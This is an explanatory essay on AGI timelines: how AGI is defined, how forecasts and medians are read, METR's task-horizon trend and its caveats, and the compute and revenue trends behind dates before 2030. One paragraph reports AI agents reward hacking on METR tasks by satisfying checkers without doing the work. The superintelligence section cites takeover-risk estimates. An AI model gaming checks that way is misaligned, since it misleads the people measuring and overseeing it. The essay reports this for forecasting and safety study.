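# AGI timelines for 2025 to 2030 and how general intelligence is defined and measured

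## What does a date for AGI predict?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an artificial intelligence (AI) system with abilities as broad as a human's. Several AI companies have made building it their stated goal, and company heads, researchers and forecasters publish dates for when they expect it. Many of those dates fall between 2027 and 2030. Dates from large surveys of researchers are decades later, and some people think AGI already exists.

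Some of that spread is disagreement about how fast the technology will move. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, a US policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the authors checked it. They note that people with the same training and data often make very different forecasts. But they trace much of the apparent disagreement to definitions, since forecasters use one term for several different events and then compare the dates.

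### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. His subject was arms races. He feared that factories and armies able to run without people could expand so fast that rival states would feel pressure to strike first, and AGI came in as the thing that would replace the people. He meant AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. (In 2026 Gubrud claimed that the field had achieved AGI.)

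The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates his suggestion to 2001.

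Burnell and colleagues quote the book's own definition of AGI as a system that has some self-understanding and self-control, solves complex problems in a variety of settings, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. This differs from Gubrud's definition. He asked whether a machine could stand in for a person at work, and a machine might do that in every existing job but be unable to do a new one.

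The meaning of "AGI" has drifted further since. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use the term to mean something well beyond human ability, or to mean consciousness. He himself separates the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He counts the first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, which he and Peter Norvig set out in 2023, breadth is enough for AGI, so AGI arrived years ago.

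### The choices inside a definition

Legg's short definition of AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg, compared nine well-known definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and pointed out that this one leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" system at least as well as the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the next two levels as the 99th percentile and performance above all humans. Limiting the comparison to skilled adults raises the standard considerably, since a program that knows twenty phrases of Portuguese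 would beat the median adult in most countries but rank last among Portuguese speakers.

Other definitions use different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets the bar at expert level in its short overview of definitions, *AGI*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires the machine to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that there is no standard human to compare with, and that humans are not fully general either, since their abilities fit a rather narrow range of surroundings. This is a fair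 point against "human-level" as a mathematical property, but a forecaster can still use the term by naming a comparison group and a test.

Definitions also disagree about which abilities count. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the focus on economic value but object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. Hendrycks and colleagues instead test ten areas of human cognition. Definitions differ most over learning, because a system can know a great deal and still be unable to learn anything new. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a company that chooses the tasks can pick them to get the result it wants.

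Most definitions of AGI don't require a body. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they are measuring the mind. Morris and colleagues say physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI, though they allow that a system may need a body to learn some things about the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field's claims, does include physical skill. One of the five tests he proposed in 2022 is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI's wording could be read either way, since a lot of valuable work is physical.

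Another question is whether one system must do everything. A firm could combine a chess engine, a translator and a tax program with software that sends each request to the right one. With enough such parts, the product would complete a long list of tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting a definition without being what its author had in mind. Burnell and colleagues are less concerned about this. They would test the whole product, including its built-in tools and modules, partly because companies often do not disclose what is inside and partly because the human brain has modules too.

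Definitions of AGI also differ in the proof they require. Morris and colleagues ask only for demonstrated ability, because waiting for actual use would bring in laws, ethics and public acceptance, which don't measure how capable the machine is. Marcus asks for human-like reliability as well, and another of his tests is to produce a 10,000-line program without a bug. The two standards differ greatly in practice, since a system that gets the payroll right half the time has shown that it can do payroll, but no employer would let it do the job unsupervised. Efficiency can be a criterion too. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. Some definitions use only economic results. METR lists two of these, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output.

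Sarma and colleagues put these events in order. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. It then goes into widely used products, and later affects productivity, labour markets or the balance of power. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of researchers, changing only the wording of the milestone moved the median answer from 2047 to 2116.

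### Reading a forecast

A usable forecast has an event, a date and a probability that the event happens by that date. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might pick a definition of AGI at the end of 2026 and write down the probability that it will be met by a given date.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% |
| 2031 | 40% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2050 | 65% |
| 2100 | 80% |

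The forecaster in this table gives AGI a 30% chance by 2028 and has a median date of 2035. Quoted alone, the first figure makes AGI sound imminent, while the second makes it sound nine years away. The median is the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, but people often misread it as the year she thinks most likely. She considers 2027 and 2028 the most likely years, averaging 15 percentage points a year, compared with 2.5 a year from 2032 to 2035. Her median is much later because her forecast has a long tail of slow outcomes, including a 20% chance of no AGI this century.

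Adding a condition to the question also changes the date, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an interviewer asks for her median *if* AGI arrives before 2100. She now leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't and looks for the date that splits the remaining 80 points in half. That is the 40% row, so she answers 2031.

The table also shows why a forecaster's date can move later even if she hasn't changed her mind. If 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, she has to spread her belief over the remaining 70 percentage points. Half of 70 is 35, and 30 plus 35 is 65, so her new median is 2050, fifteen years later than it was two years before. Real forecasters do learn other things, but someone who puts a lot of weight on the next few years should expect a jump of this sort if those years pass without AGI.

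A group's median is usually the median given by its middle member. If five people have medians of 2028, 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2090, the group's median is 2040, even though the other four have medians at least ten years away from it.

A date for AGI depends on two more conditions that often go unstated. The first is exactly what counts as the event. Forecasting platforms, where members of the public bet or submit probabilities, need questions that can be settled with a yes or a no. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys. The second is what the forecast assumes about the world. Sarma and colleagues' own analysis largely assumes that investment in AI continues, and they say a credit squeeze, a technical plateau or a public backlash would change the outlook.

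### Benchmarks, harnesses and jagged profiles

Much of the evidence behind such numbers comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions and an answer key, that anyone can use to compare AI systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the standing objection, which François Chollet made in 2019. He argued that a benchmark measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without giving the system any general power of reasoning. A simpler problem is that test questions can leak into the training data. The score may then reflect only recall, so Burnell and colleagues want tests that stay private.

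A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for what the harness adds to calling a person more intelligent because somebody handed them a calculator. In their example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of search ability if the system has a search engine. They still prefer to test the system with its tools, since people will use it that way, and they ask that the humans in the comparison get the same tools.

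A system has a "jagged profile" if it is very strong at some things and weak at others that people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is an example. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which gives up to ten points in each of ten areas, it scored ten for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. That combination would suggest a neurological disorder in a person, but such unevenness has been normal for AI. It is the main reason the choice of definition matters so much. If AI systems improved evenly, they would meet most definitions at about the same time.

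### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system proves theorems and writes software better than specialists do. It also reads, writes and answers questions on most subjects about as well as an average professional. But when a session ends, it loses everything it learned that day, and it cannot make an omelette because it has no body. Is it AGI?

| Definition | What decides the case | Verdict |
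|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth | It handles most subjects | AGI |
| $100 billion in profits | Sales | AGI once the money is in |
| OpenAI's charter: most valuable work | How much work needs hands, or a memory of last week | Open |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent" level | Whether learning that lasts one day counts as learning | Doubtful |
| METR: expert work, including months-long projects | Memory | Not AGI |
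| Hendrycks and colleagues: all ten areas | Memory | Not AGI |
| Marcus: five tests | The kitchen | Not AGI |

Hendrycks and colleagues' scale requires a score of 100% for AGI, and a system that scores zero on memory storage cannot get past 90%, however well it does on everything else. On Marcus's list, the same system could pass the programming test and the test of converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form, but it would still fail the cooking test.

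An engineer could then change the harness so that it writes a page of notes at the end of each session and gives them to the model the next morning. The model still forgets as much as before, but under Burnell and colleagues' rule the notes are part of the system, and with good enough notes the system might complete the months-long projects in METR's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't change their assessment, because they set out to test the underlying ability and distrust ways of compensating for its absence.

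The same applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that engineers will have fixed the forgetting problem by 2029, and even odds that a robot will be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen by 2038. She can honestly tell one interviewer that AGI already exists, another that her median is 2029, and a third that it is 2038, if she uses a different definition of AGI each time.

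## Who expects AGI by 2030, and what do they mean by it?

Most well-known dates for AGI come from interviews, in which the speaker gives a range of years, sometimes a definition, and only occasionally a probability. By December 2026, several AI company leaders and independent researchers had named a year before 2030, but few of them were predicting the same event.

### Demis Hassabis and the Einstein test

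Demis Hassabis co-founded the company that became Google DeepMind. He ran it until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He has long defined AGI in much the same way, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, but his predictions of when it will arrive have changed a good deal.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away". By June he was giving it perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, a Turkish newspaper's account of another interview. He gave the same range, without the probability, to Axios in December 2025 and at the World Economic Forum in Davos a month later.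 Around the end of May 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that AGI might arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected it within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in the profile, which also ran as Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

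Counted from when he spoke each time, the Davos range ran from 2031 to 2036 and the October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029, a big change in nine months. The October range falls entirely inside the one he gave in January 2025, which ran from early 2028 to early 2030, so over 21 months he moved his date several years later and then moved it back.

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) partly attributes Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also reports that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This gives him a reason to stress the nearer dates, even if he believes every date he gives.

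Demis Hassabis's best-known criterion is the "Einstein test", which asks whether an AI system could make one of Einstein's discoveries from what physicists knew beforehand. In the version the Free Press Journal (2026) describes, the system learns only what people knew up to 1911 and has to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives 1901 as the cut-off and Einstein's discoveries of 1905 as the goal.

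To run either version, a tester would have to collect text from before the cut-off, train a model only on that text, pose the problem and see whether the model produces the theory. There is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a single modern textbook in the training data would spoil the result. The tester could also give away part of the answer in how she words the question. The version with the later cut-off is easier, because physics up to 1911 already includes special relativity and Einstein's first ideas about gravity and acceleration, which are much of the groundwork for his theory.

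Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test. At Davos he said that AGI must match the highest levels of human creativity, and he named Picasso and Mozart as well as Einstein. Solving a hard equation wouldn't be enough, because the system would also have to come up with the conjecture. He added that AGI would need the physical intelligence of elite athletes, and said robotics was still far from it. The October profile, in a journalist's one-line paraphrase, mentions only the cognitive range of the human brain. That is weak evidence that Hassabis has dropped the physical requirement, but if he has, part of the change in his date comes from an easier target.

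In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably still need one or two big innovations. He had in mind continual learning (keeping new knowledge after training without losing the old), better memory, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Because nobody has made these innovations yet, a date that depends on them is hard to derive from a trend.

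### Other dates near 2028

Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, sets a much lower bar. His "minimal AGI" only has to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, such as following a set of instructions, learning a new piece of software or planning a trip. It would not have to found a new branch of physics, which people typically can't do. Years ago, Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that estimate, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and he thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived.

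Legg raised his forecast in replies on 25 November 2026, first giving a probability of over 50%, and then 65%, that AGI would arrive before 2028. His earlier forecast was for "by 2028", which can mean by the start or the end of that year, whereas "before 2028" means by the end of 2027. If he originally meant the end of 2028, he also moved the deadline a year earlier.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that AGI would come "within the next couple years" but would still be jagged, meaning better at some tasks than others. He expects it to handle almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, even in the areas where it is weaker. The headline of R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) comes from another of his remarks, that he was "70 to 80% there". That figure is his estimate of progress so far, not a probability. It doesn't imply a date either, because the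 remaining work could take longer than the work already done.

OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it could announce this goal without expecting to meet it. The goal is narrower than AGI, because a program could do machine-learning research without being able to run a classroom or negotiate a lease. But people who expect AI to speed up its own development think the other abilities would soon follow.

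Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and he calls many copies of it working together a "country of geniuses in a data center". At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. A year later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel there was a 90% chance of the country of geniuses within ten years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's notes on the interview, reports that he expected it within a few years and possibly in 2026.

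Amodei was more cautious about the next few years than about the next ten, partly because some tasks are hard to verify. A developer can automatically check whether a program runs and train a model on the result, but can't automatically check whether a business plan is good or a line of research is promising. Amodei thinks skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked this way. If it doesn't, he still expects AI to master all the checkable ones.

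Some of the best-known dates come with less detail. The *State of AI Report* of October 2026, an annual review of the field, includes "AGI 2027" but no definition of AGI, so readers won't be able to tell whether the date was right. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks public predictions, lists this prediction as missed. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has kept to 2029 since 1999. In 2002 he tied the date to a test by betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass for human in hours of typed conversation with judges. The bet has rules, but many people would now say that passing such a test falls well short of AGI.

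### Forecasts of superintelligence

Many of the forecasts from November 2026 are about superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability in most fields, rather than AGI. Paul Christiano's drew the most attention. He leads the Alignment Research Center, used to head AI safety work for the US government, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

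The one-in-three figure applies only if developers stay on their current path and do not slow down. Christiano separately put the chance of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and no government could stop them, at nearer 10% than 1% over the next year. In lectures he gave in Toronto the same month, published in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He thought the risk would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He also told the audience that such numbers are not based on a quantitative model and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

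Christiano expects a rapid acceleration once AI systems do most AI research themselves, but he also describes a slower case. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that the present pace can't last forever, but that there is no real evidence it will slow in the next four years. Judging by progress since 2018, he said, four more years could bring billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

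Minimal AGI is at least as likely as superintelligence by any given date, because a system much better than humans at almost everything could certainly do the cognitive tasks people typically do. So if Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year, he has to give minimal AGI at least the same chance over that period.

Patel predicts that by 2030 there will be AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026), which quotes his essay. He doesn't think today's systems are close to replacing office workers. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that OpenAI's GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He bases his short timeline on what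 AI will do for AI research, and he already agrees with critics that today's models get a lot wrong.

Even people who expect superintelligence soon use "timeline" to refer to several events. The blogger thezvi lists some of them: AI taking over AI research, the first large effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a takeover that everyone can see, and human extinction. Years could separate the first from the last, and some may never happen. He puts the chance of an AI that can do all of AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

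### The later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In the same conversation, published on 27 November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a runaway acceleration of AI research over the next three years at 10–20%. Patel's introduction rounds this to about 20% for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's 2040 median is consistent with his 10–20% estimate because he thinks an early explosion is possible but expects a slower route if it doesn't come. He also thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

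Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, which would put it around 2035. He used OpenAI's early definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human, and objected that people now tend to leave out physical work. His statement is a year older than most of the others here and predates every model released in 2026.

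Gary Marcus does not expect AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared the AGI date Hassabis gave at Stanford with the one Hassabis had given earlier at Davos, and agreed with the Davos date. He also accepted the Davos definition, and thought AI was "not even close" to meeting it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that high scores on well-known tests don't establish this competence, which Marcus thinks AI still lacks.

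In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. This puts him at odds with anyone who predicts a date by extrapolating the progress of language models, though his view allows for AGI arriving soon by another path. Hassabis disagrees with LeCun. He told Kantrowitz that such models will be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question is whether they will be the whole of it.

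| Who | When stated | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 (missed) |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year, if development does not slow |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI: cognitive tasks people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
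| Shane Legg | 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50%, then 65%, before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Company target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Greg Brockman | 2026 | Jagged AGI for almost any intellectual task on a computer | "Next couple years" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full cognitive range of the human brain | Two to three years |
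| Ray Kurzweil | Since 1999 | A machine that passes for human in long conversations | 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, probably within a few |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task, physical work included | About a decade |
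| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Runaway acceleration of AI research | 10–20% within three years |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | AGI as Hassabis defined it at Davos | Not this decade |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | No date; not through language models |

### Which of these people disagree?

Brockman and Hassabis both point to around 2028, but they set different standards for AGI. Brockman would accept a system with large gaps between its best and worst work. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in 2025 that AGI should behave consistently across all cognitive tasks, and he counted unevenness among the faults of current systems. Legg's forecast could also come true without Hassabis's. If by December 2027 a machine could do whatever an ordinary office worker does at a desk, but had never produced an original idea in physics,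 it would meet Legg's definition but not Hassabis's.

Legg and Erdil could agree about minimal AGI, although their forecasts look much further apart. Legg gives it a 65% chance before 2028, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A machine that does desk work couldn't fit a boiler or turn a patient in a hospital bed, and full automation would normally include both. Even for office work, a company might need years to reorganise around a system that already exists. Erdil's median is therefore compatible with a chance of minimal AGI by 2030 anywhere from the 10–20% he gives the explosion to nearly 100%.

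Marcus and Hassabis use the same definition of AGI, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In January 2026 the two were compatible, since Hassabis's range of 2031 to 2036 was consistent with Marcus's view that AGI will not arrive this decade. By October Hassabis expected AGI by 2029, which contradicts Marcus's forecast that it will not arrive before 2030.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also have a real disagreement. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gives a probability of more than 50% to the event that Erdil puts at 10–20%. Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that either probability is high enough to call for a serious plan. Erdil attributes most of their difference to the question of how far AI systems could speed up AI research if the supply of computing power stayed the same.

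## What argument puts AGI in the late 2020s?

The usual argument for AGI in the late 2020s rests on three claims. AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks, and if the trend continues, before 2030 they will complete tasks that take people months. The computing power, money and electricity behind the trend can keep growing quickly until about 2030. AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research, which could speed up progress.

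### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters cite most is METR's trend in AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures the task's difficulty rather than the AI's working time, since an AI agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR uses more than a hundred automatically checkable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. For tasks without a reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. METR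 also gives each task to the AI agent six times and records how often the agent succeeds.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is one half.

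Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Then k is about 0.85, and the curve predicts a 91% success rate on one-hour tasks and 12% on tasks that take a person a month. It puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly.

### From hours to months

In March 2026, METR judged that the best models inside AI companies probably had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three to four hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. From 16 hours, the 50% horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a work-month (about 167 hours) and about 7 times to reach a work-year (2,000 hours).

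The date then depends on how long a doubling takes. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but have grown faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, using figures from the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a work-week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so the calculation can restart from 40 hours in that month. The 80% rows below start from 3.1 hours, near the bottom of METR's range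 for March.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | Work-month | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | Work-year | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | Work-month | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | Work-year | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
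| 3.1 hours at 80%, March 2026 | Work-month | 5.8 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, March 2026 | Work-year | 9.3 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months makes the dates in the four-month column one to four months earlier. Requiring 80% reliability makes the dates nine months later at the faster pace and 16 months later at the slower one. Most of them still fall before 2030, which is a large part of why so many forecasts put AGI before then.

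### Can the line be trusted?

METR has few very long tasks. When it measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the model had nearly saturated the test, and that METR often had to guess how long the hardest tasks take people. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but the times people need for them are also estimates.

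*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the projected date by only about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

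Some apparent successes are reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic checker without doing the task. METR's reviewers look for this and rescore the runs. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, the reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Any cheating they miss makes the horizon look longer than it is.

A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and a definite right result, while an employee often has to work out what the boss wants, deal with colleagues and decide when the work is good enough. METR acknowledges this, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. In November it asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon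 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records that OpenAI and Google published of how their own AI agents perform on real work. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

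A gap of 33 times is five doublings, which would delay every date by 20 months at the four-month pace. Many of the dates would still fall before 2031, so Naam's finding about growth matters more than the gap. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports rapid improvement on longer tasks. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

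The two findings are compatible. Horizons can be roughly estimated by fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI's agents learned to do many more of the hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on the easy ones. A forecaster who cares about what AI can do at its best would see fast progress in this data, but one who cares about replacing an employee would see very little.

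Even a perfect extrapolation would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows which horizon AGI corresponds to. The AI Futures Project used METR's horizons to forecast when AI would take over programming, but its forecasters concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that they don't know what horizon that would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

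### Why so much probability falls before 2030

The trend depends on causes that can run out. In a widely read March 2025 essay, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that works on AI safety, attributed recent progress to four changes. Developers trained models on more text, added reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked), let models spend longer thinking about each question, and built better software for agents. Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he says they have so far.

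These methods need ever more computing power and researchers. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, examined the physical limits on computing power. The amount used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They considered electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays in moving data between chips, and found that electricity and chips were the tightest constraints. They concluded that developers could probably keep up the pace until 2030, which would allow a training run with about 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's.

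AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. Companies can spend revenue directly on computing power, and investors who see that revenue are more willing to fund further purchases.

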